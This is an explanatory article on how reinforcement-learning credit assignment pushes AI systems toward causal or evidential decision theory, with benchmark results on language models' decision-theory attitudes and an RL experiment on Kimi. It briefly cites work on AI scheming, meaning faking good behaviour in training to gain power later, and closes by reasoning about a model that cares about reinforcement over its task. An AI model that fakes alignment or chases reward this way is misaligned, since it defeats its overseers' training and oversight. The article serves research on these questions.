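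Developers can also change the reward itself. If they add w times the copy's reward to the system's own, the expected total is (2q − p) + w(2p − q), and its slope in p with q fixed is 2w − 1. Training with own-action credit then increases cooperation when w is above 1/2. The slope is the same whether the other player is a copy or a stranger, so the system would learn to cooperate with both. Cooperation learned from such a reward is not evidence that the system's decision theory differs from CDT.

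### Newcomb's problem

Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the system once and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. If the system one-boxes with probability p and the copy with probability q, expected winnings are

1,000,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − p).

Let p be the probability that the policy one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and q the probability that the predictor predicts one-boxing. Own-action credit holds q fixed, so expected winnings have a slope of −1,000 in p and training favors two-boxing. Shared credit sets q = p, so expected winnings are 1,000 + 999,000 × p, which has a slope of +999,000, and training favors one-boxing.

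If the predictor instead forecasts the act itself with 90% accuracy, crediting each act with the reward that follows it is enough to teach one-boxing, because that reward already reflects the forecast. The training program does not need any information about the predictor.

Shared credit raises the reward of the whole policy, but only in small steps. The predictor from the previous section fills the box with probability p⁴, where p is the system's probability of one-boxing. The full slope is 4,000,000 × p³ − 1,000, which is negative when p is below about 0.063. A system that starts at p = 0.05 has a slope of −500, so training takes it to two-boxing and $1,000 a round, even though always one-boxing would earn $1,000,000.

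### One policy that acts several times

In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if it can forget something it knew earlier in the game. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that AI systems often fit this description. Many users may run the same program at once, and no copy can access what the others observed. Another agent may simulate the program to test whether it is trustworthy, and the real program then has no record of the simulation. Privacy rules may require a system to delete what it has learned. In each case, it can be useful to treat all the runs as one player who acts several times without remembering.

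The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver passes two intersections on the way home. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4 and continuing past both is worth 1. The intersections look the same, and at the second he will not remember the first. Since he cannot tell them apart, his policy is a single number x, the probability of continuing. His expected payoff is

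4x(1 − x) + x² = 4x − 3x².

The slope is 4 − 6x, which is zero at x = 2/3. Continuing with probability 2/3 earns 4/3 on average, while always continuing earns 1 and always exiting earns 0. A player who remembers everything never gains by choosing at random in a single-player game, but the driver does, because without randomizing he must do the same thing at both intersections.

Policy-gradient training finds this policy if it treats the whole drive as one episode. If he continues once and then exits, the program credits both decisions with the payoff of 4. If he continues twice, it credits both with 1. Averaged over drives, the update is 4 − 6x. This is shared credit, because the update counts every decision that came from the same weights and affected the payoff.

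### When the whole policy's slope matches causal reasoning

A driver at an intersection can also apply CDT. He assumes that his present choice does not affect his choice at the other intersection, where he continues with probability x. He still needs a probability that he is at the first intersection. Generalised thirding, or the self-indication assumption (SIA), gives each position a probability proportional to the number of times the agent expects to be in it. The driver reaches the first intersection once per drive and the second x times on average, so the probability that he is at the first is 1/(1 + x).

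| Probability of continuing (x) | Probability of being at the first intersection | Value of continuing now | Value of exiting now | Slope of expected payoff in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 | +1.0 |
| 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 1.16 | 1.89 | −1.4 |

The slope of the expected payoff equals the value of continuing minus the value of exiting, multiplied by the expected number of intersections he reaches. At x = 0.5, for example, the difference is 0.67 and he reaches 1.5 intersections on average, which gives a slope of 1. So CDT with these beliefs favours a higher chance of continuing exactly when that would raise the expected payoff of the whole drive. At x = 2/3 he has no reason to change. This match depends on his beliefs. If he thought each intersection equally likely at x = 2/3, continuing would be worth 1.5 and exiting 2, so he would abandon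 the best policy.

Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments*, proved that when an agent observes and acts without memory, every ex ante optimal policy uses only acts that CDT recommends under SIA. If the policy gave some probability to a worse act, moving a little of that probability to a better one would raise the expected reward, so the policy would not be optimal. A commenter on the post points out that Piccione and Rubinstein had already published this result in their paper on the absent-minded driver.

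Tewolde and colleagues showed that the policies CDT with generalised thirding accepts are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the expected reward. At these points, to a first approximation, no small permitted change to the policy raises the reward. Gradient methods search for such points.

EDT can also lead the driver to his best policy, but with different beliefs. Under EDT he assumes that he makes the same choice at both intersections, so he compares values of x directly. He must then count each possible drive once, however many intersections it includes. If he gave double weight to drives that reach both intersections, he would continue only about 53% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues show that every ex ante optimal policy is acceptable to EDT with the single-count beliefs, and that every policy acceptable to EDT with those beliefs is acceptable to CDT with thirding. The converse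 of each result is false.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer apply the idea to predictors. If the predictor runs one simulation of the agent, the agent can give probability 1/2 to being that simulation. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and costs $1,000 if it is not, an average gain of $499,500. The agent acts twice, so the total is $999,000, which equals the slope under shared credit. They model a 75% accurate predictor as tossing a coin and then either simulating the agent or deciding at random whether to fill the box. Thirding puts the probability of being the simulation at 1/3, and one-boxing still gains about $333,000 on average.

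Both slopes in the twin prisoner's dilemma therefore have a causal interpretation. If an agent is sure it is the first player, cooperating lowers the first player's payoff by 1, which matches own-action credit. Now suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the first player or the copy, and cares about the first player's payoff either way. Cooperating raises that payoff by 2 if the agent is the copy and lowers it by 1 if the agent is the first player. The average gain is 1/2 per decision, which over two decisions adds up to the shared-credit slope of 1. This second argument fails if each player cares only about its own payoff, even when it cannot tell which one it is.

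### Where the match fails

A policy can satisfy CDT with thirding and still be poor. *CDT EDT UDT* describes a driver who gets 1 for exiting at the first intersection, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for continuing past both. He should always continue. But a driver who always exits reasons that if he continued now, he would exit at the next intersection and get 0, so he exits. If he continues with probability x, his expected payoff is 1 − x + 2x². The slope is 4x − 1, so a gradient learner that starts with x below 1/4 ends up always exiting.

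A policy with zero slope can even be the worst one available. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice without remembering the first time and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. Theodora's tendency to cooperate rises with Dorothea's but never reaches 0 or 1. CDT with thirding permits three policies for Dorothea. Always defecting earns about 2.08, cooperating 88% of the time earns the maximum of 2.19, and cooperating 36% of the time earns the minimum of 1.68. Training would not stay at the minimum, since after any small change it would move the policy further away, but it could end at either of the others.

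Training can also be slow to leave a poor policy where the slope of the expected reward is zero. In a simplified version of one of Tewolde and colleagues' games, the player chooses left, centre or right twice and earns 5 only by choosing left the first time and right the second. If the policy is always to choose centre, changing a single choice never earns anything, so CDT gives no reason to change. But a policy that splits its choices evenly between left and right earns 1.25 on average. A learner that already tries left and right occasionally would move towards this policy, but slowly at first, because shifting 10% of the probability from centre evenly to left and right raises the expected reward by only 0.0125.

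Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best policy is also NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding a policy that CDT with thirding accepts is probably easier, but checking whether any such policy reaches a given reward is NP-hard too.

The slope describes only small changes. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) treats the CDT value of a change as a straight-line approximation that can become unreasonable for policies far from the current one. In one of its games, a player has several chances to exit, each worth 1. If the player has ten chances and never exits, the slope is 10, so a straight line would predict a payoff of 10 for always exiting, though the game never pays more than 1. The paper also extends the match to several players, where each player's policy must be a point at which no small change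 to it helps while the others' policies stay fixed. Two copies therefore share credit if they count as one player, but each gets credit only for its own actions if they count as two.

Taylor modelled a predictor as a program that runs a copy of the agent, and found it unclear how to extend the result to an agent that can simulate the predictor in turn. Cooper and colleagues cover a wider range of predictors, but they require that the forecast change smoothly with the agent's policy and that the agent and its copies draw their choices independently. A predictor that knows the agent's random seed violates the second condition. A predictor that fills the box only if the agent one-boxes with a probability of at least 0.9 violates the first. The best policy is then to one-box exactly 90% of the time, but the slope of the expected payoff is −1,000 just above and just below that point, so it doesn't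 reflect the million the agent would lose by one-boxing any less often. Cooper and colleagues prove that when forecasts can jump like this, no reasonable beliefs about one's own position make the best policy acceptable to CDT in every case.

A further difficulty is that copies may receive different inputs. If twins wear differently coloured shoes, each knows which twin she is and has no reason to think she might be the other. CDT then recommends defection, even if both twins decide in the same way.

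### Crediting later rewards or the whole episode

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) proposes that the rewards counted in training determine whether a learner becomes updateless. Most reinforcement learning credits an act only with rewards that come after it. Casper argues that this produces updateful behaviour, in which the system does whatever is best given what it now sees. Casper also argues that a policy-gradient method that credited each act with the reward of the whole episode, including earlier rewards, would learn a form of updateless behaviour because it optimises the policy as a whole.

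The transparent-box problem is a good test because an updateless agent that sees the million leaves the $1,000 behind. The two methods can differ only if some reward arrives before the choice, so suppose the environment gives a reward of 1,000,000 when the predictor fills the box and 1,000 if the system later takes the other box. The predictor again forecasts by running a separate copy of the system. When the system sees a full box, taking the $1,000 yields 1,000 more reward than leaving it, whether the program counts only the later reward (1,000 against 0) or the whole episode (1,001,000 against 1,000,000). The system's choice is independent of the copy's, so the million reinforces both acts in proportion to how often they occur, and its effect cancels on average. Both methods teach the system to take both boxes.

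The result changes if the training program treats the copy's run as an earlier decision in the same episode. The copy also sees a full box, and the million comes after it leaves the $1,000, so even a method that counts only later rewards will reinforce that choice. Let p be the probability of leaving the $1,000 when the box is full, and assume the system takes the $1,000 when the box is empty. The slope of expected reward in p is then 1,000,000 − 2,000p, which is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so training leads to the updateless policy.

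Casper's claim does hold for a predictor that foresees the system's random draw. If this predictor is right 99% of the time and p is 0.5, the system leaves the $1,000 in 99% of the rounds with a full box. Whole-episode credit attaches the million to those choices, so the average update favours leaving the $1,000 by about 980,000, while later-reward credit favours taking it by 10. But many methods subtract a separate baseline for each observation. Since every full box comes with the same million, this baseline removes the million from the update, and whole-episode credit, like later-reward credit, then teaches the system to take both boxes.

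Another of Casper's examples, counterfactual mugging, shows the limit more clearly. A predictor tosses a coin and, on tails, asks the agent for $1. On heads, it pays the agent $10 if it finds that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that is willing to pay earns $4.50 a round on average. But the $10 arrives only in rounds where the agent has no choice to make. In a round that lands tails, the total reward is −1 for paying and 0 for refusing, so whole-episode credit trains the agent to refuse.

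Casper also suggests that a learner will tend towards EDT if it sees only the results of what it did, and towards CDT if it also learns what the other act would have earned. The claim about CDT holds for Newcomb's problem with any predictor, because a learner that sees the contents of both boxes after each round will always find that two-boxing would have earned $1,000 more than one-boxing. The claim about EDT depends on the predictor. If the predictor samples the policy, actual results also favour two-boxing, as the slope of −1,000 shows. In the smoking lesion, Casper expects a learner that sees only actual results to abstain. That is right for a learner that watches other people, but one that experiments at random learns to smoke.

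### Rewards that fall outside the episode

Where an episode ends matters in a similar way. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. It defines an episode, roughly, as a stretch of time such that training does not penalise a model for ignoring anything that happens afterwards. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith distinguishes this from whatever unit developers call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation.

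Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a prisoner's dilemma between days. Each day an agent either takes a reward of 1 for itself (defects) or gives a reward of 10 to the next day's agent (cooperates). An agent that cooperates with probability p every day earns an average of 1 + 9p a day, so always cooperating is best. Carlsmith reports that when Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of problem in 2020, simple agents trained with basic policy gradients learned to defect. As he understands it, the algorithm moves the policy towards acts that earned more that day, rather than towards the policy that made the day start well. In a footnote he says that in this sense such algorithms behave analogously to CDT.

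He calls his understanding hazy and raises a doubt about it. Suppose the agent does not know whether yesterday's agent cooperated, and the size of the update depends on how far the reward exceeds what the agent expected. A gift of 10 at the start of the day would then be a large positive surprise, so it might strongly reinforce the policy that led to it.

Based on the arithmetic, this effect appears to cancel out if choices on different days are independent. An agent that cooperates half the time has an expected reward of 5.5 a day. The table shows how far each result is above or below that.

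| | Cooperates today | Defects today |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's agent cooperated | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| Yesterday's agent defected | −5.5 | −4.5 |
| Average | −0.5 | +0.5 |

A gift produces a large update, but it reinforces cooperation and defection almost equally, and the remaining difference favours defection. These effects stop cancelling out if something makes the agent's choices on the two days alike, such as a reused random seed. Gifts would then arrive mostly on days when the agent cooperates, and the same algorithm would train the agent to cooperate.

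Developers can also teach cooperation by crediting each act with today's reward plus γ times tomorrow's. Cooperating then loses 1 from today's reward and gains 10γ from tomorrow's, so training favours cooperation whenever γ is above 0.1.

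## Which decision theory do current language models express?

Training can push a system towards either theory, depending on how the training program assigns credit. But a language model already expresses views about decision theory before anyone trains it against a copy, because it learned from human writing that includes arguments for every theory. Researchers have measured these views with multiple-choice tests and open questions, and have observed how models play games against similar models.

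### DTBench

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced the main test, DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), in 2024. It has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, of which 407 are capability questions and 130 are attitude questions. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the questions, and random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right.

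Capability questions test whether a model can work out what follows from a theory. One such question is what an agent that follows CDT does in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The agreed answer is that it defects, and a model can answer correctly whether or not it would recommend defecting.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reproduces one of the attitude questions. It describes a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 users of LessWrong, an internet forum where many proponents of FDT write. One-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. The model must say whether, given this result, it agrees more with EDT or with CDT. Each answer to an attitude question counts as agreeing with EDT only, with CDT only, with both or with neither.

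In the original study, models that did better on the capability questions, or on general tests such as MMLU, were more likely to one-box. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones answer almost all the capability questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right, or about eight mistakes in 407 questions. These questions can therefore no longer distinguish the best models from one another, or show whether attitudes keep changing as understanding improves. The index leaves out the attitude questions because they have no correct answers.

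### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic ran DTBench on Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and reported the results in the model's system card. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* quotes the card as finding that more capable models had attitudes "more favorable to EDT". *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the card, says the results lie almost on a straight line. It adds that Claude Mythos, a more capable Anthropic model, came close to the maximum on capability but was far from always giving the EDT answer.

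The results fit a trend towards FDT equally well, so they don't show that capable models favour EDT in particular. In replies that the commentary reproduces, the benchmark's makers explain that EDT and FDT almost always agree on its questions. Only a few questions, such as versions of the termite letter and counterfactual mugging, separate ordinary EDT from updateless theories, and the makers tentatively plan to add more of these. The commentary also reports that Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT.

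Another objection in the commentary is that a high EDT score partly reflects answers that nearly everyone rejects, such as not smoking in the smoking lesion. The makers reply that very few of the questions resemble the smoking lesion, and that the scoring doesn't assume EDT recommends abstaining, which many of EDT's advocates deny. One of their arguments, the tickle defence, is that the lesion influences the choice through a craving, so someone who has already noticed the craving learns nothing more about the lesion by deciding to smoke.

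Cooper, who independently checked the benchmark's questions, went through those on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT:

| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all agree with one another | 13 |
| Ordinary EDT disagrees with updateless EDT and FDT | 2 |
| EDT and FDT differ only because the question names EDT | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| Confounded by something other than decision theory | 16 |

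Most of Opus 4.7's departures from EDT that concern decision theory are in the first row, where FDT and EDT agree. If the model followed FDT consistently, it should have departed from EDT mainly where the two theories disagree. In one first-row case, a disguised version of the smoking lesion, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence recommend smoking. So the model leans away from CDT but doesn't consistently follow any one rival theory.

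In one confounded question, an AI assistant is helping Alice program an AI agent and notices that the agent will learn to behave more as CDT prescribes than as EDT does. The model has to decide whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no in all four attempts, which counts as the CDT answer. But a model could also answer no because it thinks the assistant has no duty to raise the matter. Cooper thinks Anthropic's results probably include these confounded questions, which would make the EDT score artificially low.

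Anthropic does not appear to have made the test a regular part of its system cards. Neither the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, nor the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists a section on decision theory in its table of contents.

### Asking models directly

Some LessWrong users have given chatbots Newcomb's problem. In June 2025, one reported that every model tested took one box. In early 2026, another gave the problem to seven newer models from different companies, including Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and all seven took one box. These surveys were informal and used few samples, and the second asked for the models' "personal answers", which may have influenced the results.

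In the second survey, the user also asked the models whether their answers would change if the opaque box held $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was 99% accurate, calculated that one-boxing was worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010, and switched to two-boxing. Kimi also switched. Grok did the same calculation but still chose one-boxing.

At this accuracy, EDT and FDT recommend taking both boxes, because one-boxing is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. CDT always recommends taking both, so Grok's answer fits none of the three theories. Grok may have learned that one-boxing is the right answer to Newcomb's problem without learning that the answer depends on the expected payoff.

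The same user then asked about the smoking lesion. The models that answered all chose to smoke, though Kimi had low confidence. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that Yudkowsky later suggested looking for this combination of one-boxing and smoking in Opus 4.7's answers, since one-boxing rules out CDT and smoking seems to rule out EDT, which leaves FDT. But an EDT agent that accepts the tickle defence would also one-box and smoke.

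Models can also name their preferred theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 samples, although Fable often added that it favoured the LessWrong family of theories more generally. Before the study's extra training, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 sometimes chose CDT. When it preferred another theory, it usually chose FDT or updateless decision theory, and rarely EDT.

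### Games against similar models

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma against another AI agent. Before each choice, the team gave the model a score for how similar the two players were, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The scores were made up at this stage. Each model made ten choices at each score. When the team ran the game without mentioning similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

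| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From none to full, in a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From none to full, over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From none to full |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any level |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

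The six models that went from no cooperation to full cooperation all reached it at a score between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning helps to explain this range. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and most of these assumed that it would otherwise defect. On that assumption, if X is the score as a fraction and the payoffs are +1, 0, +2 and −1, cooperating is worth X − (1 − X) = 2X − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so cooperation is better when X is above 0.5. A few models assumed instead that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice. Cooperation is then better only when X is above 0.75, the same threshold as for EDT against an imperfect copy.

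The team built a formal model of the first kind of reasoning. A player considering a change of strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. If b is 0, this gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, exact copies must play whichever shared strategy is best for both. In the team's prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 0.5. Language models matched the formal model more closely when they used more reasoning effort.

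GPT 5.4 mini tended to argue like a causal decision theorist, treating the other agent as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, even at 100% similarity. The models that cooperated did not seem to do so out of kindness, which would not require them to consider the similarity score. The team had another language model check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Every model treated its own payoff as an important consideration, while concern for the joint payoff was mostly absent. Arguments that identical reasoners will choose alike became more common as the similarity score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning texts.

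The results are less consistent in other settings. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described how different the players were rather than how similar. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when they were told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

EDT recommends cooperation only if the other player's similarity is real evidence about its choice. To test whether the models understood this, the team told them that the similarity score came from one of ten sets of questions. Some sets were relevant, such as Newcomb-like problems, but two were just records of random die rolls and coin tosses. The models cooperated about equally often whichever source the prompt named. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random sources as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively,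 when the random score reached 100%. The models therefore reasoned as EDT does without checking whether the score was evidence about the other player's choice.

The models also judged their similarity to others poorly. When the team asked them to compare themselves with another model based on its answers and reasoning, they usually reported high similarity, even on a very hard exam where the two models' answers often differed. When the team instead measured similarity by how often the answers on this exam matched, the scores were low and the models nearly always defected. Answers to moral and personality questions matched more often, which led the models to mostly cooperate.

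The paper's notes mention two other experiments. Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) told agents whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, and found that cooperation depended on this expectation, not on whether both players were the same model. Meulemans and colleagues (2026) gave agents no similarity score and let them infer similarity from the history of their interactions.

### Where these attitudes could come from

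One explanation is that models repeat the written debate. Its authors disagree, so a model's answer may depend on whose writing the question resembles. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, two-boxing was the most common answer to Newcomb's problem, at about 39%, and it was even more common among specialists in decision theory. The models' one-boxing is closer to the results of the LessWrong survey. FDT also has many more supporters on LessWrong than among philosophers, so a model that names it in 100 out of 100 samples has probably learned the forum's arguments. In the 2025 survey, some models even called the predictor "Omega", as LessWrong users do. None of those answers mentioned FDT, however, which is surprising if the forum was their main source.

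Kimi K2.6's reasoning includes both information about the LessWrong forum and criticisms of it. Before the extra training, the model chose CDT in 118 of 997 answers to the question about the LessWrong survey. In one sample where it chose EDT, its reasoning treated the majority view of a thoughtful group as evidence. Just over half of the samples where it chose CDT contained a hostile claim about LessWrong, for example that the forum was a "hive mind". These arguments are about the people who hold a view rather than the view itself, and they resemble things people write online.

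A second explanation is that better reasoning leads models away from CDT. The trend in DTBench supports this, and so does a sample of Kimi's reasoning from the first step of its extra training. Kimi had to decide whether to hold or cut its price at a fair where the other seller was a copy of itself. It first argued that cutting was better whatever the other seller did. Then it noticed that the copy would follow the same reasoning, and after going back and forth it decided to hold. A weaker model might have stopped at the first argument and cut its price.

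But a trend across models can't show what causes it. More capable models are usually also newer, so they may have been trained on more text about decision theory and gone through different later training. Specialists in decision theory are also less likely to one-box than other philosophers, which is a reason to doubt that understanding the theories is enough to move someone towards EDT or FDT.

A third explanation is the training that models receive after they have learned to predict text. The models in the similarity experiments were presumably trained on much of the same public text, yet GPT 5.4 mini always defected while six others learned to rely on a high score. Differences in later training could explain this, though the models also differ in size and design. Further reinforcement learning against copies made Kimi more sympathetic to CDT, so later training can change such attitudes.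 It is unclear whether developers' ordinary training does so, because they publish little about what it contains.

The written debate probably explains most of the content of the models' answers, since they must have learned about FDT from it, but it does not explain why an answer becomes completely uniform. Writers on decision theory disagree, so a model that only imitated them should give mixed answers, as Kimi does. Later training or better reasoning could have made the answers of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol uniform. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give DTBench to the same model before and after its later training, or train a model on text without discussions of Newcomb's problem. An easier test would be to disguise the problems in unfamiliar stories, so that it is harder for a model to recall a known answer.

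### Do stated attitudes predict acts?

Kimi K2.6 is the best case for a comparison because it appears in both kinds of study. When asked for the correct theory, it mostly preferred one that recommends cooperating with a copy, and it cooperated fully in the similarity game once the score was high, so its attitudes predicted its behavior in that game. But *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* used 32 stories about playing against a copy, chosen so that Kimi's rate of cooperation before training would vary between them. Kimi's view of the theories can't explain that variation, so details of the story, such as whether the players are shopkeepers setting prices, must also have affected its choice.

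Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent within a single game. It never cooperated at 100% similarity when the prompt did not mention the source of the similarity score, but it cooperated at high rates from 60% upwards when the prompt said the score came from a set of questions. Ten choices at each level is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a change from no cooperation to nearly always cooperating.

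Even when a model firmly believes in one decision theory, predicting what it will do also requires knowing what it believes about the other player. A reader who commented on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* generally prefers FDT but thought FDT should probably recommend defection in that study's setting. A model that names FDT in every sample could reach the same conclusion, or could judge that a supposed copy is not similar enough for the model's choice to matter.

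Models may also base their answers partly on what they think the puzzle's author wants. While deciding whether to hold its price, Kimi remarked that puzzles of this kind are often designed to elicit cooperation with a copy, so holding was probably the most accurate response. In a real market, where no author wants a particular answer, the same model might cut its price.

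## What does reinforcement learning against copies do to a language model's decision theory?

Before any extra training, Kimi K2.6 mostly favoured theories that recommend cooperating with a copy. Bell and colleagues' theorem suggests that reinforcement learning against copies would teach such a model to defect, but it doesn't cover what the model would say about decision theory. When Oesterheld and colleagues introduced DTBench in 2024, they asked whether training a language model in Newcomb-like environments would also make it favour CDT in abstract discussion. In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reported an experiment in which such training had this effect.

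### The training games

The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a single round of the twin prisoner's dilemma between Kimi and another instance of Kimi with the same weights and prompt. In one, two captains fish a small lake and each must either limit the catch or trawl everything. Others have no story and ask Kimi to pick one of two symbols. About a quarter hide the choice inside an unrelated task, such as writing a haiku, where Kimi cooperates by mentioning a river. None of the prompts contains words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

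Half of the prompts use the usual payoffs, and in the other half a lone defector gets +10 instead of +2. Four prompts also state that Kimi's choice has no causal effect on the other player's, which is the premise of the CDT argument for defecting.

At each training step, Kimi answered all 32 prompts 16 times. The program then adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. The researchers stopped after 70 steps, when training had converged, so the run used about 36,000 answers.

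In samples of its reasoning about the two sellers at a fair, Kimi still held its price halfway through training, because it thought that two identical sellers could not make different choices. At step 70 it cut the price. It still noted that the other seller would reason identically, but now concluded that both would see that cutting was better whatever the other did. It briefly considered whether its choice could influence the other seller's, but decided it could not because they choose at the same time.

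### How the grade favours defectors

The program did not pair the answers off. It graded each one by the points it would earn on average against the other 15 answers to the same prompt. With a payoff of +2 for a lone defector, the grades are:

| Cooperators among the 16 answers | Grade of each cooperator | Grade of each defector | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
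| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The training method, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the group's average reward as its baseline, so only answers that score above that average become more likely. Defectors score above the average in every mixed group. When only one of the 16 answers defects, it scores 1.06 above the average, while each cooperator scores 0.07 below.

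This holds for any prisoner's dilemma. Call the payoffs T for a lone defector, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for a lone cooperator. If k of n answers cooperate, a defector meets k cooperators and n − k − 1 other defectors, while a cooperator meets k − 1 other cooperators and n − k defectors. The defector's total is therefore higher by

k(T − R) + (R − P) + (n − k)(P − S).

Each term is positive because T > R > P > S. When T is 2, the sum is 17 for every mixed group of 16, or 1.13 points per opponent. When T is 10, the sum grows with the number of cooperators and is about 7.5 points per opponent when 12 of the 16 cooperate.

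If all 16 answers agree, every grade equals the average and the update changes nothing. The update on any one prompt therefore either lowers cooperation or leaves it unchanged. In the +2 games the group average is the share of cooperators, so Kimi's reward fell as it learned. One commenter took this as a sign that the algorithm was badly broken. The reply was that standard methods, which use own-action credit, should behave this way, and that the final policy earns more than the original against any given opponent.

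Another commenter argued that PPO, a different and widely used algorithm, would lead to EDT instead. Others expected PPO to favour defection, because all the answers in a step come from the same weights, so an answer that cooperates is no more likely to meet a cooperative opponent than one that defects. Training might still reinforce one-boxing if another AI system sets the reward by judging how well the model is likely to do, since that system could expect a model it has just seen take one box to do better.

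### What changed in Kimi's stated views

Across 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely after training as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Another moved from agreeing with neither to agreeing with CDT. On net, about 32% of the EDT-only answers flipped. A split as uneven as 24 to 2 would occur by chance only about five times in a million.

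Kimi's views changed on problems quite unlike its training games. Of the 24 questions that flipped towards CDT, only 3 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were abstract, and 3 were stag hunts, where cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too but worse than defecting if not. Both questions that moved towards EDT were abstract. Kimi's understanding of the theories hardly changed, and it still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly.

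The researchers looked more closely at the question that mentions LessWrong's preference for one-boxing, because in an earlier trial run Kimi had answered it with CDT and called the forum's users amateurs. They repeated the question about 1,000 times before and after the final run, and added some others:

| Question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Given the LessWrong survey, do you agree more with CDT? | 118 of 997 | 253 of 998 |
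| Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma? | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in that dilemma? | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Are LessWrong users systematically overconfident? | 80 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

In the first row, Kimi's rate of choosing CDT roughly doubles, a smaller change than the 3.4-fold one on the open question. Training does not seem to have made Kimi hostile to LessWrong in general, since the share of CDT answers that used a hostile term about the forum fell from just over half to just over a third. Kimi also often raised problems with EDT before it said anything negative about the forum, so the researchers think its criticism of the forum follows from the choice of CDT and does not cause it.

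The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. After training, Kimi nearly always called cooperation irrational. LessWrong users mostly favour cooperating, yet Kimi never said that the forum recommends anything irrational. In its reasoning on the third question, Kimi argued itself back into the view that cooperation is rational. A model with a settled belief in CDT would have given consistent answers.

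### Whether Kimi learned CDT

The program graded only Kimi's final choice, so training reinforced any reasoning that ended in defection. CDT offers the most familiar argument for defecting, and answers that ended in defection tended to include it. One commenter thought that this and a general association between CDT and acts people call defecting were enough to explain the shift in Kimi's views.

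The same commenter gives no argument for the view that FDT should probably recommend defection here too, but the program's grading suggests one. It scored answers by their difference from the group average, and these differences always add up to zero, so no policy shared by all 16 copies can earn them more reinforcement than another. If a model cared about reinforcement and not about the points in the story, FDT would give it no reason to cooperate, and any doubt that the others follow the same procedure would give it a reason to defect.

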